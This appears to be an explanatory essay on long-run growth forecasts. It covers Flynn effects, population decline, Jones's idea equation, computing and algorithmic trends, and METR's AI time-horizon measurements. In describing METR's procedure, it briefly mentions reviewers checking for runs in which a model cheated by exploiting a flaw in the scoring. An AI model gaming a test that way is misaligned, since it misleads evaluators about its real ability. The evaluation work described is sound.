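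The Austrian evidence for this is suggestive but inconsistent. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) compares 1,267 people tested between 2005 and 2024. Scores rose on all six subtests, while the share of variation that a single general factor explained fell by about four to seven percentage points. Andrzejewski and colleagues found that the general factor weakened much less among 1,392 Austrians between 2005 and 2018, from 90.8 to 89.2 per cent, which could have been due to chance. Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues found no weakening among 204 air force pilots and air traffic controllers, but the sample was small and the air force had selected them for high ability.

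Some psychologists call gains that do not follow *g* "hollow". Giangrande and colleagues reject the label because the harm done by iodine deficiency or brain injury doesn't follow *g* closely either, and nobody dismisses it as unimportant. They are right that a particular skill can be valuable, and Flynn's account of what improved makes the same point. He cited interviews that the psychologist Alexander Luria conducted with Russian peasants in the 1920s. Luria told them that bears are always white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow at the North Pole, then asked what colour the bears there were. They answered that they had only seen brown bears. They could reason well about their own lives but had little use for hypothetical questions. Schools and modern jobs have since made hypothetical reasoning common, and it is useful in science, law and engineering.

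On this evidence, individuals have become better at some kinds of abstract reasoning rather than at a wide range of mental tasks. It is unclear how much the most able people have gained. A 2011 study of 1.7 million American test results, described in *Scientific American*, found that the top 5 per cent of pupils had improved as fast as everyone else, but in the Austrian data up to 2024, low scorers gained the most. Gains of that kind would narrow the range of ability more than extend its upper end.

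### Ninety points in three centuries

A gain of three IQ points a decade would add 90 points over 300 years, a figure Chalmers used in his reply to Hanson. The average person of 2326 would then score 190 on today's norms. Running the same trend backwards gives the average Briton of 1900 an IQ of around 70 by the standards of 1990. The psychologist David Hambrick told *Scientific American* that such a person couldn't have followed the rules of cricket, and called the conclusion absurd. On today's norms, the average would have been zero in about 1693, six years after Newton published his *Principia*. Extending Norway's decline for 300 years is equally implausible, since it would reduce an average of 100 to about 1.

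The trouble lies partly in assuming that a trend will last and partly in the IQ scale itself. An IQ of 70 means that someone did worse than about 98 per cent of the norm sample. A person who scores 70 today usually does poorly on most parts of the test. The Briton of 1900 would have lost many of his points on abstract puzzles of a kind he had rarely met, so his mind would have been very different from that of someone with the same score today.

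An IQ score of 190 has almost no meaning. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about one person in a billion would score that high. The publisher of the WAIS-5 based the test's norms on 2,020 people, a sample that would typically include only one person above about 150. That sample is too small to establish what a score of 190 looks like, and the test does not report scores that high. A test also has a fixed number of questions, so it cannot measure improvement beyond a perfect score.

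IQ scores also cannot measure percentage growth in intelligence, because the scale has no true zero. Someone who scores 150 is not 50 per cent more intelligent than someone who scores 100, so a constant or rising growth rate has no clear meaning on this scale. At most, the twentieth-century record supports constant gains in people's standing relative to an earlier generation, and recent results do not support even that as a general rule.

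A few mental tests do have a natural unit. In the digit-span test, people repeat a string of digits they have just heard, and the score is the longest string they can manage. *The magical numbers 7 and 4 are resistant to the Flynn effect* (Gignac, 2015) compared results collected over 85 years and found no increase. Adults can repeat between six and seven digits on average, about as many as in the 1920s.

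## Population, shared knowledge and research

Humanity can do far more than it could in the 1920s, even where individuals have not improved. A civilisation becomes more capable without smarter individuals when its population grows, its people specialise, and they keep and copy what they learn.

Adding people with the same skills raises total output but not output per person. Specialisation raises what each person can contribute. Suppose a society has ten crafts, each craft takes ten years to learn, and a working life lasts forty years. Someone living alone could learn at most four crafts, with no years left to practise them. If ten people each learn one craft and trade, they can keep all ten crafts going, and each person has thirty years to practise.

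Knowledge adds still more, because any number of people can use the same idea. Any number of carpenters can make the same joint, even long after its inventor has died. In what anthropologists call cumulative culture, each generation learns what earlier ones worked out and improves on it, until ordinary people use methods that none of them could have invented alone. Hanson attributes most human growth to this process. In *AI is Acceleration*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that people gained abilities mainly through culture, that these abilities let the Earth support more people, and that people also became faster at innovating.

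### Group size and the loss of skills

Tasmania is the most famous test of whether population size affects technology. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and perhaps 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. They had one of the simplest toolkits of any recent society, apparently simpler than that of their ancestors. Bone tools disappear from the archaeological record by about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones become very rare at around the same time, although fish were still plentiful.

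The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that the islanders lost these skills because too few people were learning from one another. In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few turn out better, and a larger group is more likely to contain one of the better ones. The average change in skill from one generation to the next is

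−a + b(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners, a is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, b is how much copies vary, and ln is the natural logarithm. Skill improves only if N is larger than e^(a/b − 0.577). To take invented numbers, a skill for which a is seven times b needs about 600 learners, and one for which a is nine times b needs about 4,500. An island of 4,000 people would go on improving at the first skill while slowly losing the second.

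Above the threshold, a population of fixed size improves by the same amount each generation, as in the constant-gains reading of a trend. Population size has a weak effect in this model, since multiplying it by ten adds only a fixed amount to each generation's gain.

Henrich's critics dispute both the history and the model. The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools suited the way they lived. Some archaeologists have suggested that they gave up fish for fattier food, such as seals, which would make the change a sensible choice rather than a loss of skill. Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected in 2016 that people in foraging societies often learn from their parents instead of looking for the best expert, in which case population size need not matter. They also pointed to studies of recent hunter-gatherers, whose toolkits depend more on how risky their food supply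 is than on population size.

Studying one island cannot separate the effect of isolation from those of climate and diet, so comparisons between societies are stronger evidence, but their results conflict. Unlike the hunter-gatherer studies, a 2010 survey of fishing tools in ten Pacific island societies by Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found more kinds of tool in larger populations. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. The islands with populations in between broadly followed this pattern, with some large exceptions.

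Experiments can vary group size while holding climate and diet constant. In one reported in 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues put volunteers into groups of two, four, eight or sixteen to play a computer game in which each player could make a simple arrowhead or a more complicated fishing net. Players first saw how to make both and could then learn from others in their group. Larger groups lost less of what they had learned, improved their designs more often and were more likely to retain both skills. Other experiments have found the opposite. In a 2019 study by Nicolas Fay and colleagues, progress was slower when people building paper aeroplanes had more predecessors to learn from, perhaps because they had too much to take in.

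Group size therefore probably matters, especially for difficult skills in small and isolated groups, but it is one influence among several. Eight billion people in constant contact are unlikely to lose a basic skill such as fishing. The economist Michael Kremer considered in 1993 whether knowledge had decayed in Tasmania, but thought such cases were likely “of limited importance when looking at the world as a whole”, as Charles Jones notes in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). For a large modern population, the rate of discovery matters more than the risk of losing knowledge.

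### The idea equation

Economists often describe the growth of knowledge with a single equation. In the form that Jones uses, it is

growth rate of A = α · N^λ · A^(−β)

The symbols mean the following:

- A is the stock of knowledge. Nobody can count ideas directly, so economists usually infer A from productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and equipment.
- N is the number of people looking for new ideas. Jones's simplest version counts the whole population, on the assumption that anyone may have an idea while working.
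- α is a constant that sets the overall scale. Better laboratories or better laws could raise it.
- λ measures how much extra researchers add at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is below 1, some of them duplicate one another's work.
- β measures how much harder further progress becomes as knowledge accumulates. If β is 0, it becomes no harder at all.

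Suppose the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n. Knowledge can grow at a steady rate g only if the right-hand side of the equation stays constant. N^λ rises at the rate λn, while A^(−β) falls at the rate βg. The two cancel when λn = βg, so

g = λn/β

If λ is 1 and β is 3, a research workforce that grows by 3 per cent a year produces growth in knowledge of 1 per cent a year. Growth in knowledge tends towards this rate over time. When it is higher, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the workforce, so growth slows. When it is lower, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so growth speeds up.

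A constant growth rate in knowledge thus requires a constant growth rate in the number of people looking for it. If N stops growing, knowledge still increases for ever, but each year adds less than the year before. If growth starts at 1 per cent a year and β is 3, knowledge would take about 230 years to double and about 2,100 years to quadruple. A hundredfold increase, the figure Chalmers once used as a stand-in for superintelligence, would take more than 30 million years.

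If β is 0, however, the growth rate of knowledge depends only on the number of researchers, so a fixed number can sustain exponential growth for ever, and a rising number makes growth speed up. Many economists have built their models on this assumption, and this version of the equation would best support Hanson's original forecast.

### More researchers for the same growth

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tested the assumption by treating the growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth obtained per researcher. If β is 0, research productivity should stay the same as knowledge accumulates.

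Computer chips are a clear example of falling research productivity. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, a steady growth rate of around 35 per cent a year. But by the mid-2010s, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity had fallen by an average of 6.8 per cent a year, halving about every ten years.

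Research productivity also fell in the other fields studied, by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It fell at more than 85 per cent of the firms in a large sample, though the data on firms were weaker. The falling number of new drugs per dollar fits the same pattern.

Research productivity has fallen across the American economy as a whole, even though research moves to new fields as old ones dry up. If new fields such as semiconductors had fully made up for diminishing returns in old ones such as steam engines, it would have stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing American spending on research and similar work by the earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. Effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth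 had slowed by a factor of less than two. Together, these changes mean that research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5.1 per cent a year.

These figures are imperfect because productivity can rise or fall for reasons other than new ideas, and American growth also draws on foreign research. But these problems would have to be enormous to account for a 41-fold change. Philipp Böing and Paul Hünermund found a similar decline outside the United States in a follow-up cited by the blog Nintil.

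“Ideas are getting harder to find” is nevertheless a slightly misleading description of the result. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, and they concede that their title might more accurately have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Twenty doublings make a chip's transistor count about a million times larger, so the last doubling added far more transistors than the first. Research productivity rose tens of thousands of times when measured by transistors added per researcher, but adding the same percentage each year became harder. The percentage measure is the relevant one for a forecast that depends on exponential growth over centuries.

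The number of researchers cannot keep growing indefinitely by taking up a larger share of the population. If a country where one person in 200 does research expanded its research workforce by 4.3 per cent a year, the American average since the 1930s, while its population stayed the same, everyone would be a researcher after about 120 years. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, Jones (2023) makes the same point about the United States, where income per person has grown at a steady 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Some of that growth came from longer schooling and from devoting more of the economy to research. Both can raise growth only temporarily, so in the long run growth depends on how fast the number of people looking for ideas increases worldwide.

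### Fewer people

That number may soon stop growing. A population needs an average of about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. The world average is now 2.3, down from 3.3 in 1990, and more than half of all countries are below 2.1, according to a summary of the United Nations' latest full projections by the research institute IISD.

The UN (2024) expects the world's population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent ten years earlier. The peak comes well after fertility falls below replacement level because a population with many young people keeps growing until they age. The economist Dean Spears told the podcast Clearer Thinking that, on the UN's figures, average fertility falls to two children per woman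 in 2064 and the population peaks in 2084.

Other forecasters expect population to peak much sooner. In *Terra Incognita* (August 2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick conclude that global fertility is probably already below the replacement rate. They analysed 236 countries and territories since 1950 and found no sign that the decline in fertility was levelling off. They guess that fertility will settle near 1 in East Asia, 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that the two economists expect the peak in 2056, about three decades before the UN's date.

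Population after 2100 is much less certain, and Hanson's forecast covers centuries. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023) note in *Long-term population projections* that few demographers have made projections that far ahead. They find that if the population eventually stabilises, its size will depend on when fertility begins to recover, and that a delay of a few decades would make it permanently smaller.

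### Why a shrinking population reaches a ceiling

Jones asked what the idea equation implies if the population shrinks indefinitely. Suppose N falls at a constant rate η, so that after t years it equals its starting value N₀ multiplied by e^(−ηt). The equation then becomes

growth rate of A = α · N₀^λ · e^(−ληt) · A^(−β)

Multiplying both sides by A^β puts everything that involves knowledge on the left and everything that involves time on the right. Adding up both sides over time, with g₀ as the growth rate at the start and A₀ as the initial stock of knowledge, gives

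(A/A₀)^β = 1 + (βg₀/λη) · (1 − e^(−ληt))

As the years pass, the last bracket approaches 1 and can go no higher. Knowledge therefore approaches a ceiling:

A/A₀ = (1 + βg₀/λη)^(1/β)

If λ is 1 and β is 3, and knowledge grows by 1 per cent a year at first while the population falls by 1 per cent a year, the ceiling on knowledge is the cube root of 1 + 3, or about 1.6 times its starting level. All future research would therefore raise knowledge by only about 60 per cent.

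The ceiling exists because a population that shrinks in this way can do only a finite amount of further research. If it shrinks by 1 per cent a year, all future generations together will do as much research as today's researchers would do in 100 years if their number stayed constant. The next table compares this case with two others that also start from growth of 1 per cent. Knowledge and total output both start at 1, and income per person rises in line with knowledge.

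| Years from now | Knowledge, researchers growing 3% a year | Knowledge, researchers constant | Knowledge, researchers shrinking 1% a year | Total output, population shrinking 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.52 |
| 200 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.21 |
| 300 | 20 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.08 |

Jones calls the shrinking case the “Empty Planet” result. People end up somewhat richer than today, but their number keeps falling. The outlook is worse for civilisation's capacity than for individuals, because what humanity can accomplish depends on how many people there are as well as on what they know. After 300 years, total output is less than a tenth of its present level.

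The size of the ceiling depends on the assumptions. Jones reports a ceiling of about 1.9 for another pair of values consistent with the evidence on research productivity (λ = 0.75 and β = 2). If ideas never became harder to find, the ceiling would be about 2.7. An earlier version of his paper (2020) started from growth of 2 per cent a year instead of 1, which also gives about 1.9 when β is 3. All of these figures fall far short of "vastly increased".

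Even a small population adds to knowledge without limit if it holds steady, but one that keeps shrinking adds only a limited amount, however large it is to begin with. The nineteenth century, which people sometimes raise as an objection, produced plenty of inventions with far fewer people than today, but its population was growing and its inventors had many easier discoveries still to make.

Jones also considers how parents' choices might lead a society into this position. Parents decide how many children to have without counting the benefit a child's ideas may bring to strangers, so they can have fewer than would be best for everyone. A government that corrected this early enough could put the economy on a path where population and living standards keep rising, which he calls the "Expanding Cosmos". In his model, after a long enough delay, even the best available policy leads to the empty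 planet. This result is less secure than the ceiling, because it depends on assumptions about how people value having descendants.

### How Hanson changed his forecast

Hanson's 2012 forecast depended on historical trends continuing. In blog posts starting in 2023, he concluded that the most important of them probably would not continue.

Hanson set out the reasoning on 21 August 2023 in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*. People use up the easiest and most valuable ideas first, which slows innovation, but they also become richer and better equipped, which speeds it up. Since growth has been roughly exponential for long periods, he concluded that these two effects roughly cancel, and that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy. An economy that had shrunk to 30 per cent of its peak would therefore innovate at no more than 30 per cent of its peak rate.

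Hanson expects several other effects to make the decline worse. Firms have spent heavily on large factories and complex systems that pay off only with many customers, and they would have to abandon some of these if they had fewer customers. Workers would be older and have more retired people to support. If growth ever resumed, innovation would not return to its old pace until the economy had regained its old size, and by then people might have lost the habit of innovating. He grants that a smaller population would inherit more buildings and equipment per person and do less damage to the environment.

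His follow-up, *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, estimates how much innovation is left. He imagines two economies of equal size, one that doubles every D years and one that halves every H years forever. Since innovation is proportional to output, he asks how long the growing economy would take to produce as much as the shrinking one will in its whole future. The paper dates a point 73 years ahead to about 2097, which implies that he was counting from around late 2023.

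With output measured from a starting level of 1 a year, the shrinking economy produces H/ln 2 in total. In T years the growing economy produces D(2^(T/D) − 1)/ln 2. Setting the two equal gives

T = D · log₂(1 + H/D)

If D and H are equal, T equals them too. For example, if both are 24 years, an economy that halves every 24 years has 24 years' worth of normal innovation left.

Hanson used a doubling time of 23.9 years, the average since 1980 and noticeably slower than the fifteen years he had cited in 2012. He assumed that growth would turn to decline in about 30 years, and that the economy would then shrink as fast as the population. His results for three levels of fertility, with generations of 30 years, were:

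| Births per woman | Halving time of the economy | Innovation left after the peak | Total, including 30 years before the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 28 years' worth | 58 years' worth |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 43 years' worth | 73 years' worth |
| 1.68 | 120 years | 62 years' worth | 92 years' worth |

Hanson summarised this as less than roughly 60 to 90 more years' worth of innovation, meaning the amount a growing world would produce in that time. The shrinking world would take centuries to produce the later part of it. He expected the true figure to be a little lower, because growth would slow before it reversed.

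The last row should give about 1.77 births, not 1.68, for a halving time of 120 years, assuming the replacement level of 2.1 births that fits the other two rows. The date of the peak matters far more than this error. If the economy peaks with the population in 2056, as Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick project, Hanson's middle case leaves about 73 years' worth of innovation from 2026. If it peaks in 2084, as the UN expects, about 101 years' worth remains, which exceeds Hanson's upper limit of a century.

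At Hanson's rate of ordinary growth, the world economy would be about eight times larger after 73 years and about 14 times larger after 92 years. It would take about 159 years to grow a hundredfold. His figures are higher than Jones's ceiling, partly because he allows 30 more years of growth first and partly because he assumes that ideas do not become harder to find on balance. They are still well short of the future he described in 2012.

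Hanson used to mock science fiction set centuries ahead in which technology had barely advanced. “I now see that the joke is on me,” he wrote in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*. His default forecast had changed from a rapidly growing and closely connected world to an economic decline and a pause in innovation lasting several centuries, starting in about 40 years.

Managerial Econ's *Declining fertility rates* (2023) reprints a calculation that, with one birth per woman and a peak of ten billion people, humanity would take about 830 years to die out. Hanson considers extinction unlikely because some groups still have many children. He expects the world's population to recover through small, inward-looking communities such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, much as Christians came to dominate a declining Roman Empire. Such groups often resist new technology, but they would lose little by doing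 so in a world without innovation. Governments could pay people to have more children, but he doubts that elites would accept the effects on things they value, such as long schooling and equality between men and women.

This is a large change, but it leaves the logic of the 2012 argument intact. Hanson now doubts that the argument's condition will hold, because population growth was one of the causes of the trend and he expects that growth to end. In October 2026 he was still warning that civilisations might keep falling and rising indefinitely, although by then he was writing mainly about harmful changes in culture.

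### Replies to the forecast of a pause

A reader of the first post correctly objected that, by Hanson's own reasoning, a smaller economy innovates less but does not stop innovating. In a steadily shrinking economy, innovation approaches zero without reaching it, so "pause" is an exaggeration for the first century or so. More importantly, though, the total amount of innovation still has a limit.

Several readers thought Hanson had put too much weight on population size. One argued in the comments on Overcoming Bias that a population a tenth the size of today's might innovate more if it had much better institutions. Kenny (2023) argues in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking* that the world could prolong rapid progress by radically reducing the discrimination that keeps many people from becoming innovators. Hanson replies in effect that firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation,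 without much success.

Suppose such reforms made research ten times as effective overnight and the population then shrank by 1 per cent a year. In the idea equation, with λ at 1 and β at 3, the ceiling would rise from 1.6 to about 3.1 times present knowledge. That would make people much richer, but a one-off improvement cannot replace continued growth in the number of researchers.

Another reader offered the Black Death as a counterexample, since Europe lost up to half its people and the Renaissance followed. The Black Death shows that a sudden loss of population need not end creativity, but it is a poor guide to a decline lasting centuries, because Europe's population eventually recovered and Europeans could keep learning from the rest of the world. The existence of small countries that are rich and inventive also proves little. They use ideas from everywhere, so the population that matters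 is the combined population of all the countries producing ideas.

Living standards need not fall. In Jones's model, income per person rises all the way to the ceiling, and each generation lives at least as well as the one before. Some economists have found that income could keep growing because the same machines and buildings would serve fewer people. Jones points out that this works only if equipment wears out more slowly than the population shrinks. In practice, equipment loses at least 3 to 5 per cent of its value a year, while populations shrink by 1 per cent or less. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, a growth model from October 2026, productivity can outpace a falling population if research raises productivity enough. The model is not evidence that research does so.

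A comfortable plateau would make the end of growth much less frightening than Hanson suggests, though his earlier forecast would still fail. The models' prediction of a plateau may be too optimistic, since they assume that people never lose knowledge. A population that had shrunk by 95 per cent might struggle to keep enough specialists in every field, which is the problem Henrich thought the Tasmanians had faced.

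AI is the most serious challenge to the forecast of a pause, because N in the equation need not consist of human beings and AI could supply the missing researchers. Hanson accepted this from the start, writing that the economy could keep growing if people built cheap enough human-level AI before the decline went too far, though he thought this would be “quite a challenge”. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also say AI could change the outlook they describe. Since then, AI systems have begun to do real research, and Chen and colleagues already consider them human-level, decades before any projected peak in population.

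The number of machine researchers needs to grow only fairly modestly. With λ at 1 and β at 3, knowledge keeps growing by 1 per cent a year if the total research workforce, human and machine, grows by 3 per cent a year. If the number of machine researchers instead doubled every two years, as transistors on a chip once did, knowledge would eventually double about every six years. That growth rate would still be constant, but far higher than in the past. This assumes that the machines can do every part of the work, including experiments, and that people can afford to run ever more of them.

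## Computing power and AI systems

Hanson expected machines to improve faster than biology, and they have. The brains of human ancestors took nearly two million years to double in volume, while the cost of a calculation has halved about every year and a half since the Second World War. For most of the postwar period, however, computers could do only a narrow range of mental tasks. The range became wide in the 2020s, but AI systems are still much better at some kinds of work than at others.

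### Two centuries of cheaper calculation

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), by the economist William Nordhaus, contains the longest record of computing performance. The record starts with clerks who added and multiplied by hand and runs through mechanical calculators and punched-card machines to the computers of the early 2000s. For each method, Nordhaus estimated how fast it could carry out a standard set of operations and what each operation cost. Performance improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the measure.

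Almost all of the improvement followed a sharp break around the Second World War. A factor of that size is between 41 and 46 doublings, or one every 16 to 18 months if they all fell in the sixty years after the war. Mechanical calculators had improved before then, but far more slowly. The growth rate jumped once and then stayed high, which resembles the lumpy history that Hanson describes for human capacity as a whole.

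*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011), by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López, measures capacity instead of cost. It covers 60 analogue and digital technologies from 1986 to 2007.

| Worldwide capacity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computation | 58% | 18 months |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | 2.8 years |
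| Stored information | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Broadcasting | 6% | 12 years |

By 2007, the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions a second. Hilbert and López compared this with the nerve impulses in one human brain, which they estimated at up to about 10^17 a second. By this very rough comparison, the world's computers together matched dozens of brains, yet no computer could follow an ordinary conversation. Chalmers's view that software was the main bottleneck looks right for that period.

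### More chips and better algorithms

Computing for AI has grown faster than computing in general did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT, these quarterly additions grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed a little further since, but the evidence is too weak to rule out chance or a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

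These figures cover only new capacity. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, total capacity had passed 15 million "H100 equivalents" by January 2026. This unit expresses the computing power of all chips in terms of Nvidia's H100. Developers have also concentrated more computing power in individual data centres. The largest AI data centre had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

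Nordhaus's trend came from cheaper computation, whereas AI computation can also grow because companies spend more on it. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years, falling prices account for growth of about 1.4-fold a year, and increased spending must supply the remaining factor of 1.8. Spending cannot outgrow the rest of the economy for ever, so the nine-month doubling is a less durable trend than the eighteen-month one.

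Algorithmic efficiency, the other source of growth, rises when developers need less computation to reach the same level of ability. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated its growth rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). Individual tests of AI soon become too easy to be informative, so Ho's team used overlapping results to place many models and tests on one scale. They then compared how much training computation models from different dates needed to reach the same point on that scale. The requirement fell about sixfold a year, so training that needed 36 large data centres would need only one after two years.

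Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in ability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. He adds that outsiders have usually overestimated the computation used. If so, outside estimates of efficiency may be too low, because they divide ability by an inflated figure for computation.

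If a developer's training computation grew 2.5-fold in a year and its efficiency sixfold, this would be like having 15 times as much computation with the old methods. The two factors are linked, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### How computation became broad ability

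A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer's software gives the model a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the real word more probable. The software repeats this trillions of times. The model's average error is its *loss*. Kaplan describes loss as a measure of how well a model can compress the information in text.

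Predicting text sounds like a narrow task, but it draws on nearly everything people write about. To predict the next word of a French translation, it helps to know French, and to predict the last line of a worked physics problem, it helps to be able to solve it. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls in a regular way as computation rises:

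loss ∝ (computation)^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computation therefore lowers the loss by only about 11 per cent, which is one reason why computation had to grow exponentially. Small reductions can still matter, because a model learns common words and grammar early, and later reductions come increasingly from facts and reasoning. The same year, OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate, do simple arithmetic and answer questions after seeing a few examples, although its developers had trained it only to predict text. Earlier programs, such as chess engines, had each needed a purpose-built design.

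Since about 2024, developers have put much more effort into a later stage of training called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Models have also improved by using more computation while working on an answer, and through software that lets them run programs, search files and correct their own mistakes over many steps. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning, so it is no longer a sufficient measure of ability on its own.

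Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can with code and mathematics. Epoch AI found that progress had recently sped up on three measures of ability, all concentrated in those fields. Another test, in which models had to work without outside tools, showed no clear speed-up, though the data covered too short a period to rule one out. The recent faster gains may therefore be less general than the gains from pretraining.

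### Measuring ability in hours

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, expresses a model's ability as a *time horizon*: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the model works for two hours. It usually finishes several times faster than a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

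1. METR collects tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security. Each is self-contained and has a result that software can score.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, attempt the tasks as fast as they can. METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. The model attempts each task several times, with tools for running code. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.
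4. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success for any length of task.
5. The time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50 per cent.

The curve in the fourth step is a logistic function. If t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon, then

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b · log₂(h/t)))

where b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance is one half. The curve describes an average over tasks that differ a great deal. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

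METR then plots each leading model's horizon against its release date. Its first results, published in March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR revised the task set in January 2026 (*Time Horizon 1.1*), and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added harder tasks that November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

| Models and tasks | Doubling time |
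|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original tasks | 196 days |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days |
| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days |
| November 2026 update | About 110 days (3.6 months) |

The best public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or outperform the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

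METR found that a constant growth rate fitted the first six years much better than constant gains or a curve that accelerates towards infinity. Later figures suggest that the rate rose around 2024, but not that it has kept rising, since the doubling time of 110 days is no shorter than METR's estimates from the start of 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated growth at tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027 as companies ran out of room to increase their spending on reinforcement learning. Doubling every 110 days is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

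### From 27 hours to a working year

A working year of 50 forty-hour weeks is 2,000 hours, which is about 74 times 27 hours, or about 6.2 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the horizon would reach one working year about 22 months after November 2026, in about September 2028.

The result depends heavily on how one extends the trend.

| Reading of the trend | Assumption | Time to reach 2,000 hours |
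|---|---|---|
| Constant gains | 1.3 hours added each month, the average since March 2025 | About 126 years |
| Constant growth rate, original trend | Doubling every 7 months | About 43 months |
| Constant growth rate, recent trend | Doubling every 3.6 months | About 22 months |
| Rising growth rate | Each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months | About 17 months |

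The record gives little support to the first row. But nobody has measured a horizon close to 2,000 hours, and several features of the method make the other rows less certain than they look.

One problem is that the set of test tasks keeps changing. The January revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. It cut the time-horizon estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the times in the November set are also estimates. Measuring human times will become harder as the tasks get longer. Timing two people on each of 50 year-long tasks would take 200,000 hours, or a hundred working years.

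Errors in the measured times people take to complete tasks have a fairly small effect on the projected date. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for failed attempts and differences in people's working speed. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the arrival of a working-year horizon by about four months. The analysis could not test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which might distort the doubling time itself.

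Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may also take a larger gain in ability at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that took people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the AI systems. A model could therefore move quickly from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, but needed a much larger gain in ability to go from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the past growth was easier than it appeared. Outside the two-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises fairly evenly, which is mildly reassuring for the extrapolation, though a curve fitted to tasks of a few hours provides little evidence about tasks that take a year.

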